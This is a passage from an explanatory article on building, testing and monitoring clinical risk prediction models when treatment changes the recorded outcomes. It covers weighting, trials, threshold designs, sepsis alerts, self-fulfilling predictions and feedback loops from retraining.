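The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, as PREDICT did. Setting the drugs' effect to a fixed value corrects its direction, but at Jane's second visit the model counts the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure has fallen. Entering her blood pressure from before treatment solves this. However, that reading was missing for 37% of the women and 34% of the men who were already on the drugs when their records began.

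For other treatments, such as diet or exercise, Sperrin and colleagues modelled the effect through the risk factors that the treatments change. One of their models takes fixed effects for blood pressure, weight and cholesterol from published studies. It can predict the result of any treatment whose effect on these three is known, provided that a given fall in blood pressure has the same benefit however the patient achieves it. Its predictions differed from the outcomes by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary model. To recover the accuracy, the researchers used an ordinary model for a person's first visit and the fixed effects only for changes after it. Clinics then have to keep the values from the first visit, and the researchers acknowledge that the date of this visit is often arbitrary.

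The researchers also tried weighting as a check, but it failed. Few people had stayed on one plan for the whole period, so a small number of them received enormous weights. Some of the treatment effects estimated from the records this way were reversed, which suggests that confounding remained. This is evidence against relying on weighting alone for ten-year predictions from routine records, even with millions of patients. Effects from trials avoid that problem, but the researchers say that many of the ones they used may be biased, because the published studies did not adjust for the same features as their model.

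### Training on the trial itself

A developer could also fit the whole model to data from a randomized trial. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, the untreated group (the control arm) is a fair sample of everyone in the trial, and an ordinary model of its outcomes estimates the untreated risk. Van Geloven and colleagues describe randomized trials as the only data for which purely predictive methods are enough. A model fitted to both arms, with treatment as a feature, also works. Such a model was well calibrated in Sperrin and colleagues' simulated trial, where nobody in the control arm started treatment later.

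Trials are often too small to estimate the risk without treatment. If a trial put 100 asthma patients on the ward and 20 died, the estimated risk would range from 13% to 29%, as it did with the hospital's records, and a model with dozens of features needs far more people. Strict entry rules also keep out many of the patients whom doctors see. Positivity can fail here too, because doctors won't randomize a patient who they think clearly needs intensive care, so the trial will lack the patients whom the hospital always treated. People in the control arm may also start the treatment on their own, especially in a long trial, which brings back the drop-in problem.

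### Editing a patient's record

Newer models read a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, so it is easy to change one entry and see how the score changes. Pande, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients*, using the records of 81,401 people with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict from 90 days of each person's history whether the person would need dialysis or reach kidney failure in the next two years, which happened to 1.1% of them.

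The researchers estimated a drug's effect by scoring two otherwise identical versions of each history, one with the drug's code and one without it, and averaging the differences between the scores. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that protects the kidneys, lowered the score by 0.002 on average. Loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid, raised it by 0.007.

Changing the code amounts to entering "no" in the treatment column, so the result can be a causal effect only under the same assumptions. The rest of the record would have to contain every reason for prescribing the drug. Pande and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and say that the result for diuretics often reflects how ill the patients were. The edited histories must also resemble real ones. Patients with severe fluid overload and no diuretic may be very rare in the data, and the model's score for such a patient would be a guess,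 like the 9.9% for asthma patients on a ward where none had stayed. The codes also omit the dose, so it is unclear exactly which treatment the edit adds or removes.

Keeping the rest of the history unchanged can also remove part of a drug's benefit from the comparison. If the drug has already improved a patient's kidney tests within the 90 days, the version without the drug still includes the improved results. The same would happen if Jane's doctor entered her lowered blood pressure to estimate her risk without the drugs.

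The scores are not reliable probabilities. Of the test patients who scored above 0.883, only 21% went on to have dialysis or kidney failure, so a drop of 0.002 in the score doesn't mean that risk fell by 0.2 percentage points. The estimates are also based on only 183 patients for lisinopril and 210 for loop diuretics.

Pande and colleagues compared their estimates with later changes in kidney tests and found partial agreement for lisinopril and related drugs, and worsening test results for patients on diuretics. One of the three tests, creatinine, was available for only 4% of patients. The comparison also can't separate a drug's effect from the reason for prescribing it, because people ill enough to need diuretics would probably have worsening kidney tests anyway. The researchers treat their estimates as hypotheses for further study.

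## How should a model be tested when the outcomes were affected by treatment?

Developers usually test a model on records it did not learn from, checking its AUC and its calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the frequency of the outcome. If treatment changed the recorded outcomes, both checks measure how well the model predicts the risk under current care. A model that accurately predicts the risk without treatment can therefore score badly.

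### The wrong model passes

Suppose the invented hospital has two models. One predicts the risk under current care, which is 6.5% for asthma patients and 7.6% for the others. The other predicts the untreated risk, which is 20% for asthma patients and 8% for the others. The table shows how both models perform on 10,000 new patients who match the original ones. The first number in each cell is actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, so 1.00 means the model predicted the correct total.

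| Deaths used in the test | Model of the risk under current care | Model of the untreated risk |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded deaths | 1.00, AUC 0.51 | 0.81, AUC 0.49 |
| Recorded deaths on the ward only | 1.07, AUC 0.49 | 1.00, AUC 0.51 |
| Deaths if nobody had intensive care | 1.23, AUC 0.44 | 1.00, AUC 0.56 |

The model of risk under current care scores best on the usual test and is perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each group. Against the deaths that would occur without intensive care, it ranks patients worse than chance, because the asthma patients account for 200 of those 920 deaths and get the lowest score. It also predicts too few deaths. The overall ratio of deaths to predicted deaths, 1.23, understates the problem for asthma patients, since the model predicts 65 deaths among them and 200 would occur. An evaluator should therefore check calibration separately for the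 groups that doctors treated most often.

### Weighting the test data

The evaluator can't observe those 920 deaths, but can estimate them from the 8,200 patients who stayed on the ward, using the same weights as before (10 for each asthma patient and 1.11 for each of the others). To check calibration, the evaluator compares the weighted death rate with the average prediction for all 10,000 patients.

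For the AUC, the evaluator takes every pair made up of one ward patient i who died and one ward patient j who survived, and checks whether the one who died had the higher score. Each pair counts as often as the product of its two weights:

weighted AUC = (sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over pairs in which i has the higher score) / (sum of wᵢ·wⱼ over all pairs)

Ties count half. A pair made up of an asthma patient who died and a survivor without asthma counts 10 × 1.11 = 11.1 times. In the invented hospital, this weighting gives exactly the 0.44 and 0.56 in the last row of the table.

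Testing without weights on the ward patients, as in the middle row, hides most of the error because asthma patients are only about 1% of the ward. It can also make a correct model look wrong. In the variant where doctors kept mostly mild asthma cases on the ward, 14% of the asthma patients there died, so a correct prediction of 20% would seem too high.

*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends weighted testing to outcomes that take years to appear. It cites a review in which none of 13 studies of prediction under intervention had tested how well the predictions performed. When treatment starts later, as in the clinic example, the method stops following people once they depart from the assumed treatment plan and weights those who remain. The evaluator has to estimate the weights from the test data, because doctors there may make different treatment decisions from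 the doctors in the data used to build the model.

They tried this in 1,000 simulations of 3,000 people, about half of whom started treatment at some point. When the model was correct, the weighted measures matched those from a simulated perfect test in which everyone followed the plan. Testing only on people who never started treatment made the same model look badly calibrated and no better than giving everyone the average risk, partly because of the immortal time bias described earlier.

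The weighted measures also detected models that the researchers had deliberately made worse. When the researchers violated one of the method's assumptions, the weighted results became biased, especially for calibration. The weighted results were still closer to the truth than the unweighted results in 58 of 64 comparisons in one set of simulations and 52 of 64 in another.

Keogh and van Geloven then applied the method to 43,190 Americans who joined the waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years.

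| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed ÷ predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Both models are well calibrated on average, but the model of risk after a transplant barely ranks patients better than chance. This may be because patients fare much the same after a transplant, or because the model misses the differences that affect their outcomes. These figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

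The test was also easier than a test on new patients would be. The researchers took up to 13 snapshots of each person over time and divided the snapshots at random between development and testing. Based on their counts, at least 18,000 people must have appeared in both sets.

A more basic problem is that testing a model on the same kind of records used to build it can miss errors caused by information missing from those records. If the invented hospital had not recorded severity, developers would predict 14% for asthma patients instead of the true 20%, as in the earlier variant. An evaluator who weighted the test data by asthma alone would also get 14% and wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly calibrated. Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model of the outcome and give the right answer if either is correct, but they also need the records to contain the reasons for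 treatment.

### When treated patients do better than predicted

Weighted testing for the untreated risk does not use the treated patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital, a correct model of the untreated risk predicts 180 deaths among the 900 asthma patients in intensive care, but only 45 die. The difference of 135 deaths could be interpreted as a calibration error or as lives saved by intensive care.

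*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives five conditions under which the doctor would be right. Three are versions of the assumptions needed to estimate the untreated risk from records: consistency, no unmeasured confounding and positivity. The other two are that the model's predictions carry over to the new patients and that its formula is correct.

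Meijerink and colleagues give an example using synthetic data based on a Dutch radiotherapy clinic. They trained a model on 750 patients who had received conventional photon therapy, then applied it to 93 later patients who received the newer proton therapy. The model predicted that 47% of these later patients would have had trouble swallowing six months after photon therapy, but only 25% did after proton therapy. The estimated benefit was therefore 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 31. If the clinic had also become better at planning photon doses by then, the true benefit would be smaller. They recommend checking the predictions in related groups of patients, and the 207 people who still received photon therapy in the later period would be an obvious choice.

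### Trials that randomise patients or doctors

An evaluator can test predicted untreated risks directly in the control arm of a randomised trial. Chance decides who goes untreated, so calibration and AUC can be calculated without weights. If 1,000 of the invented hospital's patients were in a control arm, about 100 would have asthma and 20 of those would die, which would be enough to show that a predicted risk of 6.5% is too low. The other arm can be used in the same way to test the predicted risk with treatment. Strict entry rules and treatment drop-in limit this test just as they limit training on a trial.

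The same trial can estimate what would happen if doctors followed a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe doing this by averaging the outcomes of patients whose randomly assigned treatment happened to match the model's policy. Suppose a trial randomly assigns half of 2,000 patients to intensive care, and the hospital is considering two policies that would each send one patient in ten there.

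| Policy | Patients whose assigned treatment matched it | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Send all the asthma patients | 1,000 | 77 (7.7%) |
| Send none of them, and one in nine of the others | 1,000 | 88 (8.8%) |

This answers the question of which policy would lead to fewer deaths if doctors always obeyed it. In practice some doctors would not.

Researchers can find out what happens when real doctors see the scores by randomising the doctors. In a cluster randomised trial, they randomly choose which clinics or groups of clinicians get the model, then compare all the patients of those who got it with all the patients of those who didn't. Cooper and colleagues proposed a design like this for the Pittsburgh pneumonia model. The bail trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed instead randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw the score.

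A cluster trial tests the effect of giving doctors the model, but it doesn't test whether the individual predictions are correct. Doctors in every clinic still choose whom to treat, so comparisons between treated and untreated patients remain confounded. If doctors at the invented hospital ignored every low score for an asthma patient, the trial would find no harm, but the 6.5% estimate would still be wrong. An accurate model could also show no benefit because nobody acted on its predictions.

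Cluster trials can also miss serious harm to a small group. Following the recorded risks at the invented hospital would raise deaths from 749 to 848 per 10,000 patients. A trial would need about 12,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised whole hospitals, because patients at the same hospital tend to be alike. Among asthma patients alone, deaths would rise from 6.5% to 20%. About 100 of them in each arm would give the same chance of detecting that increase, but the researchers would have to decide before the trial to look at that group.

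Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that when a cluster trial is cheap, developers may build an ordinary model of the recorded outcomes and use the trial to test whether it is useful. When a trial would be costly, impractical or unethical, they prefer models that predict the outcome under each treatment. Given the numbers above, the first option seems safe only if the trial is large enough to detect harm in the groups that doctors treated most often.

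### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

If an institution treats everyone whose score is above a cut-off, an evaluator can estimate the treatment's effect on people near the cut-off by comparing those just above it with those just below it. Perdomo and colleagues used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, with the Wisconsin dropout scores.

The standard version assumes that the model and the cut-off stay fixed and that one person's treatment doesn't affect anybody else's. Both assumptions fail if a hospital updates its model during the study. A score of 12% from the old model may not mean the same as 12% from the new one. The new model also learned from earlier patients' outcomes, so one patient's treatment can affect whether a later patient's score crosses the cut-off.

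In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues account for changes to the model and cut-off by calculating what every patient would have scored under each version. After one update, each patient has two scores. The evaluator compares treated and untreated patients with similar pairs of scores, so differences between the versions no longer distort the comparison. With many updates, the evaluator first uses a statistical method to compress each patient's scores into a few numbers. The evaluator then fits one curve to the outcomes of treated patients and another to those of untreated patients, and averages the gap between the curves over people whose current score is near the cut-off.

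Updating the treatment cut-off during a study can help the evaluator by allowing a direct comparison between similar patients who were and were not treated. For example, a patient with a risk of 12% might receive treatment early in the study, when the cut-off is 10%, while a similar patient goes without it later, when the cut-off is 15%.

The method requires that outcomes change smoothly with the scores, that the evaluator can reconstruct the old scores, and that doctors cannot move a patient across the cut-off, for example by taking a second blood pressure reading. The researchers tested it in simulated programmes to prevent heart disease, with 3,000 patients in each. They updated the cut-off or the model in stages after a fixed initial period.

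| What changed during the study | Outcome | Estimated effect at the final cut-off (95% confidence interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a prevention visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 points |
| Cut-off, for a new cholesterol drug | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
| Cut-off, to reach a target level of benefit from a cholesterol drug | Change in cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
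| Model, recalibrated to match recent outcomes | Cardiovascular events | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 points |
| Model, with race and gender removed | Cardiovascular events | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 points |

The estimates were close when only the cut-off changed. When the model changed, they were more than 40% too large, although the intervals included the true effect. Each row shows a single simulated study. Over 2,000 repetitions, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives, including weighting. These simulations have not yet tested the method with a real clinic's missing data or with doctors who ignore the cut-off. If some doctors ignore it, the method estimates the effect of scoring above the cut-off, which is smaller than the effect of the treatment if the treatment works. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to wait before the first update, update rarely,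 and keep each change small.

A threshold design can't reveal the mistake in the pneumonia model. If the model gives asthma patients scores far below the cut-off, the comparison will include hardly any of them, however much they would gain from treatment.

### Sepsis alerts and the moment of treatment

Some models score patients repeatedly, so an evaluator also has to decide which scores to count. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, offers hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model updated its score every 20 minutes, and its inputs included doctors' orders, such as those for antibiotics. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood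 culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

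Most of the apparent accuracy of Epic's model came from scores given after doctors had begun to act. Some of the drop in accuracy when those scores were left out was due to thinner records early in a stay. A simple model that used no doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score from each stay. This may understate the accuracy of Epic's model, because patients without sepsis can have days of scores to take the highest from, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours.

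A newer version of Epic's model did better in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran it on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in one health system, in Massachusetts and elsewhere, and hid the scores from clinicians so that alerts couldn't change care. Its AUC was 0.89 for sepsis under a common research definition, Sepsis-3. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order reduced this to 0.75, still well above chance. Counting only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, probably because the study dated the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so this cutoff excluded very few scores.

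The AUC of 0.89 also depends on who was in the data. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and many of those patients were probably easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 before any cut for treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the newer version, reports an AUC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 when every score counted separately.

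A warning that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3. At one alert threshold, the newer Epic model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, though the two studies may have dated onset somewhat differently.

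Dropping the late scores removes the doctors' suspicion from the predictions but leaves the effect of treatment in the outcomes. If early antibiotics stop an infection before it damages the organs, the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, and a correct early warning counts as a false alarm. Kamran and colleagues' test is therefore a fair measure of whether the model could give doctors new information, but not of how well it predicts the risk of sepsis without treatment.

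### A protocol for an evaluator

Following a checklist doesn't ensure that an evaluator tests the right target. Dutta and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, but a complete report can still describe a test of the risk under current care. The cancer checklist that Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise has a similar weakness, because models can meet its criteria even if they ignore treatment or include it without considering why doctors chose it.

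1. Write the target in one sentence, including the treatment, the realistic alternative, the period and the moment of prediction.
2. In each group of patients, count how many went untreated and record when the others started treatment. Where almost nobody went untreated, report that the records can't test the untreated risk.
3. If the model scores people repeatedly, count only the scores from before staff began treatment or ordered tests because they suspected the condition.
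4. Report calibration and AUC against the recorded outcomes, and label them as a test of the risk under current care.
5. Repeat both with weights for each treatment option, and show calibration separately for the groups that doctors treated most often. Then calculate how far the results would move if the treated patients had been sicker than their records show.
6. If a trial enrolled similar patients, compare the predictions with the outcomes in each of its arms.
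7. Run the model with its scores hidden, then randomise clinicians to see them or not, with enough patients to detect harm in the groups from step 5. If randomisation is impossible and the institution acts on a strict cut-off, compare people on either side of it, and keep a copy of every version of the model and the cut-off.

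## What happens once the model's own advice starts to change the outcomes?

Once staff act on a model's scores, the scores influence who gets treated, so later records reflect both the model and the doctors' own judgement. Institutions usually monitor a model in use by checking whether its predictions still come true, which can mislead them in two ways.

A useful model can look inaccurate because, as with the sepsis alerts, a warning that leads doctors to prevent the event appears in the records as a false alarm. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warn that the more effective a model and the resulting treatment are, the faster the model will seem to degrade.

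A harmful model can also look accurate. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients the model predicts will die, the resulting deaths match its predictions.

### When AUC rises because more patients die

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out both the condition for harm and when monitoring would miss it. In the setting described earlier, a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome can be good, such as surviving six months, or bad, such as a heart attack. A model is a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy if one group fares worse than under the old policy while the AUC stays the same or rises.

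In the radiotherapy example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the treatment doesn't prolong life for patients with slow-growing tumours but doubles the six-month survival rate for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | |
| Alive at six months if all get radiotherapy | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.60 |
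| Alive at six months if only slow-growing tumours get it | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 0.71 |

The new policy costs 100 lives, and the AUC goes up because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that when hospitals reserve a treatment for people with a good forecast, and the treatment helps people with good and bad forecasts alike, the AUC can't fall after deployment. Taking the treatment away from people with a bad forecast widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups, and so does giving it for the first time to people with a good one. The first change does harm and the second does good, but the AUC rises in both cases, so an evaluator who looks only at the AUC can't tell them apart.

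The meaning of a change in AUC therefore depends on whom the hospital treats under the model and whom it treated before.

| Treated under the model | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| People with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| People at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| People at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

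In the last row, a successful treatment brings the high-risk group's outcomes closer to everyone else's, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had dropped would lose a model that worked. In the researchers' simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. The table also doesn't cover hospitals like the invented one, where doctors had treated some patients in each group.

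Checking calibration reveals the problem that the AUC doesn't show here, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful either. If a model was calibrated before deployment, each group's score equals its old outcome rate. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, the score also equals the new rate, so the rate hasn't changed. The group's treatment must then have either stayed the same or changed without affecting the rate.

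The proof covers one yes-or-no feature. With many features, people who share a score can respond differently, and a new treatment that helps half of them and hurts the other half equally would not change their average outcome. The model would then look perfectly calibrated even though its advice had changed many people's outcomes.

### Withdrawing life support

Doctors' own forecasts can fulfil themselves in the same way. After a severe brain haemorrhage or a cardiac arrest, doctors and families often stop life support because they expect no meaningful recovery. Nearly all of these patients then die, so nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, Becker, Baxter and colleagues (2001) found that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of a patient's outcome, and warned that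 models which ignore it would be biased.

The later study *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients with serious haemorrhages who received full treatment, with no new do-not-resuscitate orders, for the first five days. A standard score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only about 20% did. The study had no comparison group, and patients whose families agreed to five days of full treatment may have had better prospects to begin with. Still, a gap of 30 points is hard to attribute entirely to selection. Survival can also mean severe disability, which some patients would not have wanted.

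In *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest*, Elmer, Torres and colleagues (2016) studied patients whose life-sustaining therapy was withdrawn within 72 hours, earlier than guidelines advise. They estimated that about 26% of these patients would have left hospital alive if treatment had continued, and 16% with good function. They based this on a comparison with similar patients whose treatment continued. The estimates are too high if the doctors who stopped treatment had seen bad signs that are missing from the data.

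Retraining a model on outcomes that its own advice has changed strengthens its self-fulfilling predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an invented example in which a model predicts 9% survival for patients with lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers a heart-lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, so none of these patients gets one and more of them die. The next model predicts 0%. If the machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out.

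### The hospital that retrains every year

In the invented hospital, patients with high scores get treated, and retraining makes the scores swing back and forth. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive each year, and the hospital gives its 1,800 intensive care places to the group with the higher score. At the end of each year, it trains a new model on that year's deaths.

| Year | Score: asthma / others | Asthma patients in intensive care | Recorded risk: asthma / others | Deaths |
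|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | none | 900 | 6.5% / 7.6% | 749 |
| 1 | 6.5% / 7.6% | 0 | 20% / 7.2% | 848 |
| 2 | 20% / 7.2% | 1,000 | 5% / 7.6% | 738 |
| 3 | 5% / 7.6% | 0 | 20% / 7.2% | 848 |

Monitoring in the first year rightly triggers an alarm, because the model predicted 65 deaths among asthma patients and 200 occurred. The hospital retrains, and under the second model every asthma patient goes to intensive care. Monitoring triggers another alarm at the end of the second year, because the new model predicted 200 deaths among asthma patients and only 50 occurred. Its AUC has also fallen from 0.57 on its training records to 0.48. By the usual measures this model has failed, although it led to fewer deaths than the doctors' own decisions. The hospital therefore retrains again, and the third model, like the first, predicts low risk for asthma patients.

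Over many years, deaths average 793 a year, 44 more than before the hospital had a model, even though every model in the sequence describes its training records perfectly.

Training on all the years together, instead of only the latest, slows the swing but doesn't stop it. The high death rate among asthma patients in year 1 stays in the data, so they keep getting intensive care in years 2 to 6. But each of those years adds 1,000 asthma patients with a 5% death rate. By the end of year 6 the pooled risk for asthma has dropped to 7.4%, just below the other group's 7.6%, and in year 7 the hospital again sends no asthma patients to intensive care. This happens about every sixth year, and deaths average roughly 756 a year.

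Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed the general case of this loop. They assume that staff see a score, act on whatever they can change, and act more strongly when the score is higher. A new model then learns from the results without accounting for the old score. Each new score is therefore a function of the last one, and a higher score now leads to a lower recorded risk next time.

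Take a group with an untreated risk of 40%. Suppose that for every point of predicted risk, the extra care removes half a point of actual risk:

next score = 40% − 0.5 × current score

If care removes half a point of risk for every point of the score, a first score of 40% is followed by 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the scores approach 26.7%. If care removes a full point for every point of the score, the scores alternate between 40% and 0% forever. There is always one score that matches the risk it leads to. Liley and colleagues proved that if, around that score, an extra point of predicted risk removes a point or more of actual risk, the scores end up alternating between two values unless the first one happens to be the matching score.

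They assume that each round brings new patients and that the effects of earlier care have worn off. In their other examples, harm can occur without oscillation. In one, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. A new model trained on patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. Similarly, if a risk assessment leads a population to vaccinate widely against flu, the next assessment may make the vaccine seem hardly necessary.

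### A stable model can be a bad one

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it predicts is risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Let D(θ) be the data that appear once people act on a model with settings θ. Retraining that model means choosing the settings that best fit D(θ).

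A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ, though people often treat them as the same.

Each coin has a mark X, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θX, and the forecast itself nudges the coin:

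actual probability of heads = ½ + μX + εθX

μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and the coin is marked +1. A model trained before anybody acts on forecasts would predict a 70% chance of heads. Once people act on that forecast, the coin lands heads 74% of the time, so the next model predicts 74%. The one after that predicts 74.8%, and the predictions converge to 75%, where the forecast matches the actual rate of heads.

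The optimal model predicts heads with 83.3% probability, but its forecast influences the coin, which lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. If heads meant death, the model would lower its error by raising the risk of death for the patients it already rated most at risk. "Optimal" here refers to prediction error, so a hospital that wants fewer deaths has to include deaths in the model's objective.

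Under certain conditions, the two kinds of model are close together and retraining leads to the stable one. The main condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The invented hospital doesn't meet this condition, because all the asthma patients lose their places at once when asthma's score drops below the other group's.

The hospital does have a balance point, at which 829 of the 1,000 asthma patients get places. Both groups would then have a recorded risk of about 7.6%, and a model that predicted 7.6% for everyone would be accurate for both. About 757 patients would die each year, compared with 738 if every asthma patient got a place. Yearly deaths under pooled training also average close to 757. Monitoring would not detect a problem with such a model, because its predictions would match the recorded outcomes.

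Later work has looked for ways to make retraining end at an optimal model rather than a merely stable one. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) does this by adding a penalty to each round. Liley and colleagues instead define the goal as the fewest bad outcomes achievable with a fixed budget for care, and show that ordinary retraining doesn't generally reach it, even when the scores stabilize.

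### Retraining on simulated hospital care

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated these effects using 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses in three scenarios. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model does not flag.

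| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model of death, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model of kidney injury, then builds a model of death | The model of death loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The second scenario matters for any hospital that uses more than one model. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths. The developers of the later model may not know that the earlier one influenced their data. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports the researchers' conclusion that records from patients whose care a model influenced may be unsuitable for training other models.

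The ranges are wide, and the simulated losses depend on assumptions about how doctors will respond to alerts. If a hospital's doctors ignored most alerts, the model would lose little accuracy, but the hospital would also benefit little from it. These figures are therefore more useful as evidence that retraining can backfire than as a forecast of how much accuracy any one hospital's model would lose.

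### Recording what staff did with the score

Many remedies begin with better records. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking which patients' care a prediction influenced, and when. A useful log would include each score, the model version, whether anyone saw the score, what treatment followed and when it started.

In the invented hospital, adding treatment to the records would break the cycle. If the developers pooled records from the year before the model was introduced with those from years 1 and 2, but left out treatment, they would see a risk of 10.5% for asthma patients and 7.5% for the others. Both figures will change with next year's treatment decisions. Recording treatment would let the developers separate four groups: treated and untreated patients, with and without asthma.

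| Three years pooled | On the ward | In intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 220 deaths among 1,100 (20%) | 95 among 1,900 (5%) |
| Without asthma | 1,880 among 23,500 (8%) | 140 among 3,500 (4%) |

These rates stay the same whichever group gets the places, so a model trained on them would keep sending asthma patients to intensive care.

This works because the hospital's policy changed from year to year. In year 2, every asthma patient was in intensive care, so that year's log alone can't be used to estimate their risk on the ward. When staff follow a model strictly, the reason for each treatment is known, which removes hidden confounding, but some groups have no untreated members, so the developers have to use older records. When doctors sometimes overrule the model, each year's data includes both treated and untreated patients, but the doctors may have overruled it because of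 something that isn't in the data. Asking them to record their reasons would help.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* sets out four situations that such a log has to make it possible to tell apart. In the simplest, a new treatment arrives with the model and only flagged patients get it. In the second, the treatment already existed and the model prompts doctors to use it more, but everyone who would have had it before still does. In the third, some patients lose a treatment they would once have had. In the fourth, something else, such as a new guideline or another model, changes treatment at the same time, and a log of the scores alone isn't enough to separate its effect from the model's.

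The log should also show how often staff follow the advice. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that if staff usually follow it and the predictions then stop coming true, the model may be succeeding. If they rarely follow it, the model's influence is a much less likely explanation for the drop in accuracy, and the model may simply be wrong. The same report should include counts of deaths by group. In year 1, deaths among the invented hospital's asthma patients tripled, and a manager could have seen the problem from that number without an AUC.

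### Keeping a group without the score

Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. The model can't affect their care, so it doesn't influence their records. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's shows the effect of using the score.

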